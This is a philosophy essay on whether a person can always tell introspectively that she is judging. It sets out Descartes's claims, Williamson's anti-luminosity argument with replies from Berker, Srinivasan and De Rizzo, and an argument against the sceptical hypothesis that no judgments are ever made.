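# Knowing Whether One Is Judging: Introspective Access to One's Own Judgments

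## What judging is, and what it would be to tell that one is judging

Philosophers usually use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as one's feelings, thoughts, desires and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, though they agree on little about how it differs. To judge is to take something to be true at a particular moment, and one question about self-knowledge is whether someone who is judging can always tell that they are.

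In daily life, people rarely ask how someone knows what she thinks. *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025) gives an example: if a friend thinks there is beer in the fridge, we might ask why she thinks so, but asking how she knows that she thinks so would be close to pedantic. People accept each other's authority about their own thoughts without argument. The Cartesian tradition turns this authority into a general principle, which could be false even if the authority is mostly deserved.

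One example can illustrate most of the distinctions. A woman gets up from her desk, looks out of the window, sees drops on the glass and open umbrellas in the street, and concludes that it is raining.

### Judging and its neighbours

Back at her desk she is soon absorbed in a tax form. She still believes that it is raining, and would take an umbrella if someone called her out, but she is no longer judging it. A belief is a standing state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes believing that it is raining as typically involving a disposition to treat that as true wherever it bears on one's reasoning, and a disposition of this sort can outlast a tax form or a nap. (The same encyclopedia calls a belief "occurrent" while it is at the front of the mind. "Belief" without an adjective will mean the standing state.)

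Judging can happen without belief too. Suppose the woman has known for years that a neighbour's sprinkler wets that pane every morning. Half awake, she sees the drops, concludes that it is raining, and a second later corrects herself. For that second she judged that it was raining, though her settled view about the pane never changed. Silins, in *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, allows for such slips. He also doubts that a judgment is just a belief that has become conscious, because beliefs often cause judgments, and a cause must be distinct from its effect.

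Schwitzgebel describes a harder case in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, that of a person who sincerely judges that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if they were not. He concludes that it is not quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. The case shows that we can't simply infer belief from judgment, though it isn't a clear example of judgment without belief. Even an account that ties the two closely leaves them distinct. *Belief as the Power to Judge* (2020) treats belief as a power and judgment as the mental act that actualises it, and having a power is different from exercising it, just as being able to swim is different from swimming.

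Before she got up, the woman wondered whether it was raining. She was only entertaining the thought that she judged to be true a minute later at the window. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished entertaining a thought from judging it. In the extracts collected as *Some Frege Passages*, to judge is inwardly to recognise that a thought is true, and to assert is to communicate that recognition. A false judgment is still a judgment, as the sprinkler case shows, even though the word "recognise" may suggest otherwise. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the step from entertaining to judging consists in. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgment and belief, in early modern philosophy* (2017) describes widely differing answers from that period alone.

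Imagining is a more vivid way of having something in mind without taking it to be true. Under a clear sky, she can picture a downpour for a story she is writing. Guessing is closer to judging, because a guess picks an answer. With the curtains drawn and a friend pressing her for a yes or no, she may say "raining" the way she might call heads in a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) mentions perception experiments that depend on the difference between guessing and judging, in which researchers insist that participants guess what was in front of them even when they feel that they do not know. A participant can guess correctly without having judged that the answer is true.

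Asserting is a public act. Someone asserts without judging when she tells a child that it is raining, to keep him indoors, while she can see that it is dry. She judges without asserting whenever she concludes something and keeps quiet. Judging is also distinct from inner speech, the silent talk in which she says "it's raining" to herself. Inner speech often accompanies a silent judgment, but she may also run through the words because they come from a song. One can even say pure nonsense to oneself, which leaves nothing to take as true or false. Silins thinks it may well be possible to judge without voicing or imagining any sentence at all, and a driver who sees the lights change and brakes seems to be an everyday example.

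A person also can't always tell from the words in their head what they are doing with those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge retells an example in which a woman standing by her son's crib finds herself thinking "have another". She can't tell from the words alone whether they express a real wish for a second child or an idle daydream.

### Content and attitude, and three questions

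Most of these contrasts have the same structure. When the woman wonders whether it is raining, fears that it is, and concludes that it is, the content (that it is raining) stays the same, while her attitude, the stance she takes towards that content, changes. Judging is one such attitude, alongside doubting, hoping, guessing and imagining.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a model of the mind, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection, in which having a belief or desire means storing a representation in a metaphorical "belief box" or "desire box". The same representation, say that one's father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday, could be in either box. To know one's own desire, a monitoring mechanism copies the representation, puts "I desire that" in front of it, and stores the result in the belief box. Alvin Goldman objected that the model does not explain how the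 mechanism detects which kind of attitude it is dealing with. Copying the representation preserves its content, but a state is a belief rather than a desire because of its dispositions and causal relations, which no simple mechanism could discern. Whether or not the model is right, the objection gives a reason not to assume that someone who knows what she is thinking also knows which attitude she is taking towards it.

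So an agent can ask itself whether it is judging, what it is judging, and why. It may be able to answer the second question but not the first. The woman in bed at night who hears a patter on the roof, for example, may be sure that her thought is about rain but unsure whether she has concluded that it is raining or merely suspects it.

"Why" is harder to answer than it looks, partly because it has two readings. She may be asking for her reason, and answer that there were drops on the pane. Or she may be asking what caused the judgment, which could include a forecast that she heard at breakfast and has forgotten. People answer this causal question badly. In studies by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people explained their preference for one of several identical products by its quality, when its position seems to have determined the choice.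 These studies are often cited against self-knowledge in general, but they concern whether people know why they judge as they do, and have little bearing on whether people know that they are judging. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that people can know their attitudes, as opposed to the causes of them, with near certainty.

### Direct access, the access principle and infallibility

Access to one's own mind is direct when it does not rely on observing or interpreting one's behaviour, words or situation. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror learns it indirectly, in a way that anyone else in the room could. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge illustrates indirect awareness with a person who knows that it rained last night because the pavement is wet, and so has to be aware of one thing in order to become aware of another. The woman at the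 window would have indirect access to her judgment that it was raining if she could find out that she had made it only by noticing that she had picked up an umbrella.

The entry further distinguishes two kinds of directness. Awareness of a state is epistemically direct if one need not rely on awareness of anything else, and metaphysically direct if no event or process comes between the awareness and the state. Only the epistemic sense matters for telling that one is judging. Even if a hidden brain process connected someone's judgment with her knowledge of it, she would not be working out from evidence that she was judging.

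Access to one's own judgments can be direct without being certain. Silins defines immediate justification, his version of directness, as justification that does not rest on one's justification for believing anything else. He points out that this describes how one gets the justification and leaves open how strong it is. Smithies, in *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, takes two related terms from Alex Byrne. Access to one's own mind is peculiar if it differs in kind from anyone else's access to it, and privileged if it is better. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* notes that neither entails the other. A person could have a way of knowing her own mind that nobody else can use but that is not very good.

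With "p" standing for any content, the two principles that matter most can be set side by side:

The access principle is that if an agent judges that p, it can tell directly that it is judging that p. Infallibility is the claim that if an agent takes itself to be judging that p, it is judging that p.

According to the access principle, someone who is judging can know that they are. A stronger principle would be that whoever is in a state actually believes that they are in it, but Smithies shows that this fails even for pain. An infant feels pain without having the concept of pain, and an athlete hurt during a match may not notice until it ends. Neither believes that they are in pain, yet Smithies holds that both have a way of knowing it, which the infant is not equipped to use and the athlete is too busy to use. Philosophers call a condition luminous if whoever is in it is in a position to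 know that they are, a definition that Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, takes from Timothy Williamson. The access principle amounts to the claim that judging is luminous and that the knowledge is available directly.

The access principle rules out judging without being able to tell that one is judging, while infallibility rules out believing that one is judging when one is not. An agent may be subject to this kind of ignorance without being subject to this kind of error, or the reverse.

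Suppose a farmer in a long drought can tell that she is judging whenever she judges something, so the access principle holds for her. But she longs for rain so badly that she sometimes thinks she is judging that it is raining when she is only hoping that it is.

An extremely cautious clerk credits himself with a judgment only after he has spelled it out and checked it, and he is then always right. One morning, while absorbed in a telephone call, he sees the rain, concludes that it is raining and reaches for his umbrella. At that moment he could tell what he has concluded only by noticing the umbrella in his hand. The access principle is therefore false of him, even though he is infallible about the judgments he credits himself with.

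Actual cases tend to involve ignorance and error together, which may be why people conflate the two principles. In an initiation trick that Smithies describes, a student expects a red-hot poker but gets an ice cube. He feels cold but doesn't believe that he feels cold, which is ignorance, and he believes that he feels pain when he feels none, which is error.

### Two meanings of "transparent"

Writers on self-knowledge often use the word "transparent" for two unrelated ideas. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, uses "transparency" in the older sense, for the thesis that a suitably alert and conceptually sophisticated person is always in a position to know whether she is in a given mental state. He rejects the thesis, giving the example of a man who believes he does not care who wins a match until his disappointment at the result reveals that he had hoped for a different one. Williamson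 argues that the man was in no position to know about his hope while he had it.

The other sense, which goes back to a remark by Gareth Evans, is about looking through to the world. When the woman is asked whether she thinks it is raining, she looks out of the window instead of inspecting her mind. Writers disagree about what one sees through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one looks through the mental state at the world it represents, while *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a discussion of Byrne's work, holds that on his view one supposedly sees through the world outside the mind.

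A philosopher can accept either idea and reject the other. Silins, for example, thinks that looking to the world is a good but fallible guide to what one believes. Here, "the access principle" refers to the idea of the open mind, and "the transparency method" refers to finding out whether one believes something by asking whether it is true.

### The two halves of "telling whether"

Williamson's thesis is about knowing *whether* one is in a state, while the access principle is only about telling *that* one is judging. Being able to tell whether one is judging means being able to recognise both that one is judging when one is and that one is not when one is not.

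Being able to tell when one is judging does not require being able to tell when one is not. Someone in dreamless sleep is not judging anything and cannot tell that she is not. This is consistent with the access principle, which applies only to people who are judging. Even someone awake can lack knowledge without being able to find out. Williamson describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Lincoln has just been shot dead. The citizen does not know that Lincoln is President, because it is no longer true, but he reasonably thinks that he knows it, and nothing available to him would show him that he does not. Whether a waking person can likewise fail to judge without being able to tell is a further question, since judging that Lincoln is President, unlike knowing it, does not depend on whether he is.

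The transparency method is lopsided in the same way. If one asks oneself whether it will rain a month from now, the answer is "maybe", but if one asks whether one *believes* it will, the answer is often "no". Silins therefore claims the method only as a guide to the presence of beliefs, not their absence.

Infallibility about one's judgments is also not enough for being able to tell whether one is judging. An agent that never took itself to be judging would be infallible about its judgments because it would have no chance to go wrong, but it might have no way of finding out, on a given occasion, that it was not judging.

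Even if the woman can tell that she is judging whenever she is, she may not be able to tell when she is not. She could try to tell that she is judging and, if she failed, conclude that she is not, but only if she could recognise the failure. The farmer at her window cannot recognise it. She is not judging that it is raining, but as far as she can see, she has tried to tell that she is and succeeded.

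## Descartes's assumption, and whether it can hold always

### What Descartes held

Descartes's best-known claim about his own mind is much narrower than the access principle. In the *Meditations* (1641) he imagines that a supremely powerful deceiver controls his thoughts, and finds one thing about which even the deceiver could not mislead him while he attended to it: that he is thinking, and therefore exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument, the cogito, depends on the certainty of one particular belief and not on any general relation between mental states and beliefs about them. It isn't specifically about judging either. Someone who is doubting, or picturing a downpour, is also thinking, and she could be certain of that without having any idea whether she has concluded anything. (The judgment "I am thinking" is self-verifying, since making it is enough to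 make it true. Few judgments about one's own mind come with that guarantee.)

Descartes makes his general claim in his replies to the fourth set of objections to the *Meditations*. In a passage that De Rizzo (2025) quotes in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, he finds it self-evident that nothing can be in the mind, as a thinking thing, without the mind being aware of it. He writes that "we cannot have any thought of which we are not aware" at the moment we have it. Williamson (1996), in *Cognitive homelessness*, reads Descartes as holding that nothing in our own minds is hidden from us.

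The claim covers judgments, because Descartes counts affirming and denying among the activities of a thinking thing. In the Fourth Meditation, he says that the intellect only presents an idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or holds back. When a woman at her window wonders whether it is raining, her intellect supplies the thought, and she judges only when her will affirms or denies it. According to Descartes, people fall into error because the will reaches further than the intellect and assents to ideas the intellect has not clearly perceived.

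On this account, a judgment is something the thinker does, which may partly explain why it seemed obvious that she would notice it. But the account also separates the assent from the idea. Being aware of the idea of rain would not by itself make her aware that she has assented to it, so Descartes needs his general claim about thoughts to cover the assent too.

Four years before the *Meditations*, in the third part of the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes wrote something hard to reconcile with the general claim. He had decided to follow the opinions of the most sensible people around him, and to learn them by watching what people did instead of listening to what they said, partly because many people do not know what they believe. His reason, which Silins discusses, is that the act of thought by which we believe something differs from the act by which we know that we believe it, and "the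 one is often found without the other". The English could mean only that people often have beliefs they have not thought about. Silins points out that the French, *elles sont souvent l'une sans l'autre*, applies in both directions. On that reading, Descartes also allows that the act by which we normally know of a belief can occur without the belief, which comes close to denying infallibility.

The two passages can mostly be reconciled. The *Discourse* is about opinions that conduct reveals over time, while the reply to the objections is about thoughts as they occur. Someone might be unable to say what his settled opinions are and still be aware of each judgment as he makes it. The reconciliation is incomplete because Descartes speaks in the *Discourse* of an *act* by which we believe.

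Descartes may also have meant less by "aware" than "able to know". De Rizzo attributes luminosity to him only if awareness is enough for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about John Locke, who wrote that when we see, hear or will anything, we know that we do so. Locke probably meant that we are conscious of our thoughts, not that we have a justified belief about each one. Descartes was also more guarded about infallibility than his reputation suggests. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he writes that we can perceive our sensations and emotions clearly if we take great care to judge no more than we are inwardly aware of, but that this rule is very difficult to observe.

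So the access principle strengthens Descartes's claim that nobody has a thought without being aware of it, by adding that this awareness puts one in a position to know which attitude one is taking. In another respect it is much more modest than his claim, because it concerns only judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection, no major contemporary philosopher believes that everything mental is open to introspection, and early visual processing is a standard example of something that is not. Such examples do not count against the access principle.

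### From judging to guessing

The access principle implies that judging is luminous, meaning that anyone who is judging is in a position to know that she is. According to Williamson's explanation of "in a position to know", which De Rizzo quotes, a person may not know the fact yet, but nothing prevents her from knowing it, and if she has done what she is in a position to do to settle the question, she does know it. The principle would therefore be refuted by a single case in which someone judged without being in a position to know that she was judging.

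Williamson argues that hardly any condition is luminous. He exempts trivial ones, such as the condition that one exists, which holds in every case. In his example, someone wakes up freezing at dawn and warms so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, until she feels hot at noon. He means the argument to cover any condition that a person can leave by imperceptible steps, and judging seems to be one.

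Suppose the woman is giving a garden party this evening. At noon the sky is black, she judges that it will rain, and she has the tables carried indoors. Over the next three hours the cloud thins, too slowly for her to notice any change from one second to the next. By three she no longer has a view about whether it will rain. If a friend insisted on a yes or no, she would say "rain", but only as a guess. All afternoon she does everything she can to settle whether she is judging that it will rain.

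Williamson uses "confidence" to mean how much someone relies on a claim in deciding what to do. De Rizzo retells Williamson's example of Lottie, who knows that only one of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery will win. She knows that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she has not formed the belief that it will lose, and she may not rely on its losing at all. In this sense, the woman's confidence in rain is high at noon, when she plans her evening around it, and close to zero at three, when she would say "rain" but wouldn't move a chair because of it.

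Between noon and three she passes through states that we loosely call expecting or suspecting rain. She may also come to judge, quite firmly, that it will *probably* rain, but that is a different judgment. The argument concerns only whether she is judging that it *will* rain.

Number the seconds from time 0, at noon, to time 10,800, at three o'clock. The argument has four premises:

- Start: at time 0, she is judging that it will rain.
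- End: at time 10,800, she is not judging that it will rain.
- Access: at every time, if she is judging that it will rain, she knows that she is.
- Margin: at every time before the last, if she knows that she is judging that it will rain, she is still judging it one second later.

Access follows from the luminosity of judging. If judging is luminous, a thinker who is judging is in a position to know that she is. Because she is doing everything she can to settle whether she is judging, she knows whatever she is in a position to know about it.

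By Start, she is judging at time 0 that it will rain. By Access, she knows at time 0 that she is judging this, so by Margin she is also judging it at time 1. The same two steps show that she is judging it at time 2, and repeating them shows that she is judging it at time 10,800, which contradicts End. At least one premise must therefore be false. Start and End just describe the afternoon, so we must reject Access or Margin, and Williamson rejects Access.

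Weatherson explains why this argument, though it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, is different. In that puzzle, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something less, so a single grain ends up counting as a heap. If Margin were the claim that someone who is judging at one moment is always judging at the next, it would by itself imply that she is still judging at three if she was judging at noon, and we would have to reject it. But Margin applies only if she *knows* that she is judging. Anyone who gives up Access can therefore accept Margin without absurdity, although this does not show that Margin is true.

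### Why knowledge might need a margin

The idea that knowledge must be safe from error supports Margin. In an example from *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013), someone looks through her window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a picture of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because the rain could easily have just stopped, and she would still have believed it was raining.

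Safety alone does not give us Margin. It rules out only false *belief* in similar situations, and the woman might stop believing that she is judging at the exact second she stops judging. Berker (2008) makes this point in *Luminosity Regained*. One could get Margin by also assuming that whatever she believes at one second she also believes at the next, but this assumption brings back the puzzle of the heap, since at some second she must stop believing that she is judging.

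Srinivasan closes it with the assumption that people who believe something in one situation have some disposition to believe it in a very similar one. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999, even if she happens not to think so on a given occasion.

Suppose that time 6,000, at twenty to two, is the last second at which the woman is judging that it will rain, and that she rightly believes then that she is judging this. Almost nothing has changed at time 6,001. Even if her belief about herself has also stopped by then, it could easily have lasted a second longer and been false. Her true belief at time 6,000 is therefore too precarious to be knowledge. The argument does not depend on "judging" being vague. Srinivasan notes that even if we imagine a condition with a perfectly sharp boundary, a case right beside that boundary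 will raise the same problem.

### Does the argument apply to an act?

Feeling cold can last all morning, but judging is an act, and the woman does not keep performing it for an hour and forty minutes. She may judge at noon that it will rain and then just go on believing it. The stages of the afternoon are then stages of a standing belief, which the access principle does not cover.

We can repair the example by dropping the passage of time. In Williamson's argument, a "case" is a possible situation with a person and moment picked out, and the cases need not follow one another. We can imagine 10,801 possible versions of the same noon, each with a slightly paler sky than the one before. In each version, the woman asks herself once whether it will rain and answers once. She judges when the sky is darkest and guesses when it is palest. The four premises still apply if we replace "one second later"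 with "in the next version", and no act has to last longer than acts of judgment do.

A quick act also raises a problem about timing. On theories that treat introspection as detecting one's own states, a short time may pass between a state and the judgment about it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. By the time the woman knows that she is judging, she may have finished. Berker considers a related worry about the original example, that deciding whether one feels cold may take longer than a millisecond. He answers it by spacing the cases further apart, but that doesn't help with an act that is over before anyone could decide anything about it. A defender of the access principle must count knowledge gained immediately afterwards, or the principle fails for every quick judgment, including the clearest ones. If such knowledge counts, the argument succeeds.

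A series of tiny steps could lead out of assent even if assent, as Descartes describes it, is all or nothing. It is enough for the argument if whatever underlies the act changes by degrees, as the woman's confidence does. Similarly, a light switch is either on or off, but a finger can press it with slightly less force than it takes to flip it.

Some judgments have no such gradual basis. De Rizzo describes someone in Oxford who watches a man walk slowly towards them and suddenly realises that he is Timothy Williamson. Before that moment the observer had no confidence at all that it was him, so nothing corresponds to the woman's last faint judgment. A great many everyday judgments may be like this, but the access principle is about every judgment, so one gradual series is enough for a counterexample. Saving the principle on these grounds would require claiming that judging always starts and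 stops suddenly, which is hard to believe about opinions on the weather.

### Tying judging to the impression of judging

Berker's main reply is that Williamson's argument assumes something that defenders of luminosity deny. Perhaps judging and the impression of judging are connected by nature, so that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she is judging takes herself to be judging only if she is. In that case, the careful woman could not falsely take herself to be judging at time 6,001. Her impression at time 6,000 would not be precarious, and we would lose the reason for accepting Margin. Berker does not prove that such a connection exists, but he claims that it is plausible, that defenders of luminosity have always believed in something like it, and that Williamson's argument gives no reason to reject it.

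Weatherson describes how this could work physically for feeling cold. The same brain state might be both the feeling and a belief that one has it. If judging worked this way, the state that made it true that the woman was judging would also be her impression that she was judging. Weatherson considers it a wide open question whether people's minds work this way even for sensations.

The connection Berker needs is infallibility, limited to people who have reflected as carefully as they can. He therefore uses the converse of the access principle to protect it. On this view, someone who longs for rain so badly that she mistakes her hope for a judgment must not have reflected enough. If her mistake could survive any amount of reflection, Berker's reply would not apply to her. Srinivasan adds that philosophers have often posited such connections in order to vindicate luminosity, in which case the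 connections lend it little support. Berker thinks instead that these philosophers accept luminosity because they already believe in the connection.

Williamson designed his official defence of Margin to survive such a connection. Even if the woman no longer *believes* at time 6,001 that she is judging, she is still almost as confident of it as she was a second before, and this confidence is now misplaced. Srinivasan argues that almost believing something false in a nearby case is enough to prevent knowledge. In her example, Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns, the front row real and the back row fake. She counts as believing something once her confidence reaches 70%. She is 70% confident that the front row consists of barns and 69% confident that the back row does, so she has no false belief, but it would be odd to say she knows that the front row consists of barns.

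Berker thinks this requirement is too strict. He imagines measuring felt cold in units called freezons. Someone's feeling falls from 50 freezons at dawn to minus 50 at noon, her confidence that she feels cold falls along with it, and she stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. It seems absurd to call her beliefs unreliable. He says a warning light that turns red above a certain temperature can be reliable even if it doesn't change colour instantly.

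Srinivasan replies that a person's confidence can track a condition without being reliable. Her character Henry watches a glass fill, and his confidence that it is at least half full always equals the proportion of the glass that is filled. So when it is a fifth full, and anyone can see that it is not half full, he is still 20% confident that it is. She grants that someone whose confidence jumped at exactly the right point could always know, which would make the condition luminous for them, but she claims that we are not built like that. This seems to me the right place to locate the dispute, though her examples do not settle it, because it is hard to have a firm intuition about whether Henry knows that the glass is half full at the moment it becomes so.

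De Rizzo argues that beliefs about one's own beliefs may be built in just this way, and his argument could be extended to judgments. When we ask whether someone believes that it will rain, we are comparing her confidence that it will rain with her confidence that she believes it. One possibility is that she is completely confident that she believes it once her confidence in rain reaches a threshold, and has no such confidence below that threshold. She would then no longer have her misplaced near-certainty at time 6,001. Another possibility is that her confidence that she believes it always equals her confidence in rain. She would then be like a device that displays whatever a thermometer reads, and De Rizzo argues that it makes no sense to demand a safety margin from something that tracks its object so exactly.

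The garden party fits neither possibility well. With the threshold, the woman would never be unsure whether she was judging or guessing, but people often are. With the exact match, she would be in Henry's position. If her confidence in rain at half past two were 0.2, her confidence that she believed in rain would also be 0.2, when it should be plain to her that she did not. De Rizzo cites experiments in which people's confidence in their decisions about what they see correlates with their accuracy. He presents these only as indirect support, and a correlation is much weaker than a clean jump or a perfect match.

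### What survives

Even if Margin is true, the argument establishes very little about any one afternoon. The only second at which the woman must be judging without being in a position to know it is time 6,000, because she is judging then but not a second later. If knowledge requires a margin wider than a second, the failures will extend further back, perhaps over the last minute, but not to noon, when the sky is black and the tables are already indoors. She is not merely guessing in any situation much like that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Keith DeRose with the same point about sensations, that if someone is now very cold, her belief that she feels cold would not be false in a nearly identical situation.

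A weaker principle therefore survives: whenever someone is *clearly* judging, she can tell directly that she is. The case next to the last clear one is unclear, but she is still judging in it, so her belief that she is judging is still true. She may not be able to tell that her own case is a clear one, because the woman also moves from clearly judging to less clearly judging by imperceptible steps, and the same argument applies to those steps.

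The two-sided claim, that one can always tell *whether* one is judging, may be even harder to defend. Ramachandran (2009), in *Anti-luminosity*, holds that Williamson's argument against the luminosity of feeling cold fails, but he offers what he calls a simple refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold. The argument that relies on Start also does not help anyone who suspects that there are no judgments at all, since Start is the premise that the woman is making one.

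Even at time 6,000, the woman may correctly believe that she is judging that it will rain. The argument shows only that this belief is not safe enough to count as knowledge. De Rizzo calls a state "bright" if anyone in it is in a position to *believe* that they are in it, which is a weaker condition than being in a position to know it. So Descartes could have been right that we are aware of every thought when we have it, even if that awareness does not always amount to knowing what we are doing.

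## The hypothesis that no judgments are made, and the argument against it

One premise of the garden-party argument is that the woman judges at noon that it will rain. A more radical sceptic would not accept this. According to the no-judgment hypothesis, the agent makes no judgments, and anything that seems to be a judgment is something else. On this hypothesis, when the woman sees the drops on her window, something happens in her that leads her to say "it's raining" and pick up her umbrella, but she does not take it to be true that it is raining and has never taken anything to be true.

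The hypothesis can be about a single agent or about everyone who has ever lived. Most arguments for and against it work the same way in both versions, but the difference matters when we ask who could find out that it is true.

### What the sceptic doubts

People more often doubt whether our judgments are any good than whether we make any. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, uses "scepticism about judgment" for doubt about our capacities for judging. He says this doubt pushes people to cite facts about their own minds instead of facts about the topic. Asked whether it is raining, someone who gives in would say only that she feels inclined to judge that it is. Williamson thinks we should resist the pressure, because it comes from the impossible ideal of always being able to identify our evidence without trouble.

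A single judgment, true or false, refutes the hypothesis that no judgments are made, so it doesn't matter here whether judgments are reliable. The half-awake woman judged falsely when she mistook the sprinkler for rain, so her mistake is enough to refute it. Claiming only that one is inclined to judge doesn't answer the sceptic, since a person could be inclined to judge all her life and never judge.

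The hypothesis also differs from suspending judgment. Someone who suspends judgment about the rain considers the question without settling on an answer. If she did this with every question, she would make no judgments, but she would also have no reason to think she was making any. The hypothesis is about people who seem to themselves to be reaching conclusions all day.

In the usual stories about deceiving demons, the demon does not remove judgments. In *External world scepticism and self scepticism*, Thorpe (2022) retells the story from Descartes's First Meditation in which a demon destroys the external world, including the thinker's body, but lets his thoughts continue as before. He still believes that it is raining, although there is no rain. Thorpe then imagines a demon that also destroys all selves, while the thinking continues without anyone doing it. A demon that made the no-judgment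 hypothesis true would only stop the thinker from taking anything to be true. It would spare the thinker and the rain, and could also spare her mental images, inner speech and feelings of conviction.

Thorpe explains why the claim that we have imperfect access to our minds is not yet scepticism. Being sometimes wrong about our mental states, or sometimes unable to know of them, does not mean that we know nothing about them. For a second or a minute, the woman in the garden may be unable to know that she is judging. The no-judgment sceptic goes further and claims that she has never known it.

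### Who has come near to asserting it

Eliminative materialists hold that common sense is badly mistaken about the mind, and that at least some of the states it attributes to people, such as beliefs, do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts two ways a theory can change. Physicists revised what people believed about light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they still accepted that light existed. Doctors concluded that there were no demons when they stopped using them to explain strange behaviour, and eliminativists expect people to reach the same conclusion about beliefs.

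The eliminativist Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that common-sense psychology has stagnated, that it does not explain dreaming, learning or mental illness, and that folk physics and folk biology turned out to be radically mistaken. His critics reply that a theory can be incomplete without being false, and that we predict one another's actions very well by talking about beliefs and desires. Another objection is that we can notice our own beliefs. Churchland answers that people may "observe" beliefs in themselves as others once "saw" demonic spirits, because a theory has taught them what to find.

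Even so, these philosophers have only come close to asserting the hypothesis. William Lycan notes that nobody accepts without qualification that no creature has ever had a belief or a desire. The Churchlands, and at times Stephen Stich, have endorsed this claim as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

Eliminativists also write mostly about belief, and not all of their arguments apply to judging. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon based a 1990 argument on certain connectionist models of memory, which store information across a whole network, so that no separate part stands for any one proposition. If human memory works like this, there may be nothing in the woman's head that is her standing belief that it is raining. But such a network might still settle on an answer when someone asks it a question, so people could perhaps make momentary judgments even if they have no standing beliefs.

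An argument against content would be more damaging. *Transcendentalism About Content* (Devitt, 1990) describes an eliminativist who denies that anything has a content that we can explain in terms of truth and reference. A judgment needs a content, so if there are no contents, there are no judgments, and no doubts, hopes or guesses either. The no-judgment sceptic doesn't need to go that far. The sceptic could allow that the woman entertains the thought that it is raining, and deny only that the woman ever judges it to be true.

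Scepticism about meaning also threatens the content of judgments. The sceptic in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what makes it true that someone who has used the word "plus" meant addition by it. She could have meant "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she has never added larger numbers, her past answers fit both, and the sceptic argues that nothing else about her settles which she meant. If this argument works for words, it may also work for thoughts, and then there would be no fact about whether the woman judged that it was raining or judged something subtly different.

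Kripke's "sceptical solution" concedes that there are no facts about meaning but keeps our talk about meaning, because this talk has some use other than stating facts. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, points out that a successful argument of this sort would commit us to a mild form of eliminativism. We could still say "she judges that it is raining", as long as we did not think we were reporting a fact about her.

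### The argument

A Cartesian can reply to the sceptic with a short argument. It is a reconstruction, which combines the access principle with a principle about deduction that Thorpe calls Closure. It has four premises:

1. Access: if I am judging, I can tell directly that I am.
2. Instance: I am judging now.
3. Exclusion: if I am judging, the no-judgment hypothesis is false.
4. Closure: I can know what I see to follow from what I know.

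The conclusion is that I can tell directly that the no-judgment hypothesis is false.

Suppose the woman goes through the argument at her window. She is judging that it is raining, so by Access she can tell directly that she is judging. She sees that if she is judging, the hypothesis is false. She can therefore know, by Closure, that the hypothesis is false.

She deduces the conclusion from something else she knows, but she still knows it directly in the sense that matters here, because she doesn't have to consult her behaviour, words or situation.

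Instance and Exclusion together imply that the hypothesis is false. Access and Closure are meant to show that she can tell it is false. Someone who rejects only Access or only Closure can therefore agree with the Cartesian that people make judgments and disagree only about how they know it.

The argument needs only one judgment that the thinker can recognise, so the failures of access at twenty to two do not undermine it. If Access is restricted to clear cases of judging, the woman can use her judgment about the rain hammering on the glass.

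However, one can't use the argument to test whether one is judging. An agent that had never judged anything might run through the same four lines in inner speech. Instance would then be false and the argument would fail, but no one could tell this from the lines alone.

### Denying each premise

Someone who denies Access can still think she knows that the hypothesis is false. She would have to find out indirectly, for example by noticing that she has picked up an umbrella and asking what could explain it. Peter Carruthers denies Access because he holds that people learn of their own judgments only by inference.

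Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) gives two reasons to think that we can't infer everything we know about our own minds. One is that when you think "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias", you know at once that you thought it. You can't have inferred this from your behaviour, because the thought has not yet had time to affect it. The example gives Access only limited support, because Boghossian presents it as a case of *entertaining* a proposition. It shows at most that you know directly what you are thinking, and leaves open whether you know directly that you judge it to be true.

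His other reason is a regress. Suppose that a belief based on evidence is justified only if the person knows that she has the evidence. To infer from the umbrella that she has judged that it is raining, the woman must then know that she believes there is an umbrella in her hand. If she has to infer that too, she needs to know of some further belief, and so on without end. So at least some of her knowledge of her own mind can't rest on inference. The regress doesn't arise if, contrary to the supposition, the umbrella is good evidence whether or not she knows what she believes about it. The argument is also compatible with the weaker claim that *some* judgments are hidden from direct access.

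Denying Instance at one moment does not commit anyone to the hypothesis, since people in dreamless sleep are not judging but may make judgments at other times. Denying Instance at every moment does amount to accepting the hypothesis, and nobody can correctly judge that it is true. Anyone who judges that she is judging nothing is wrong, because she is making a judgment.

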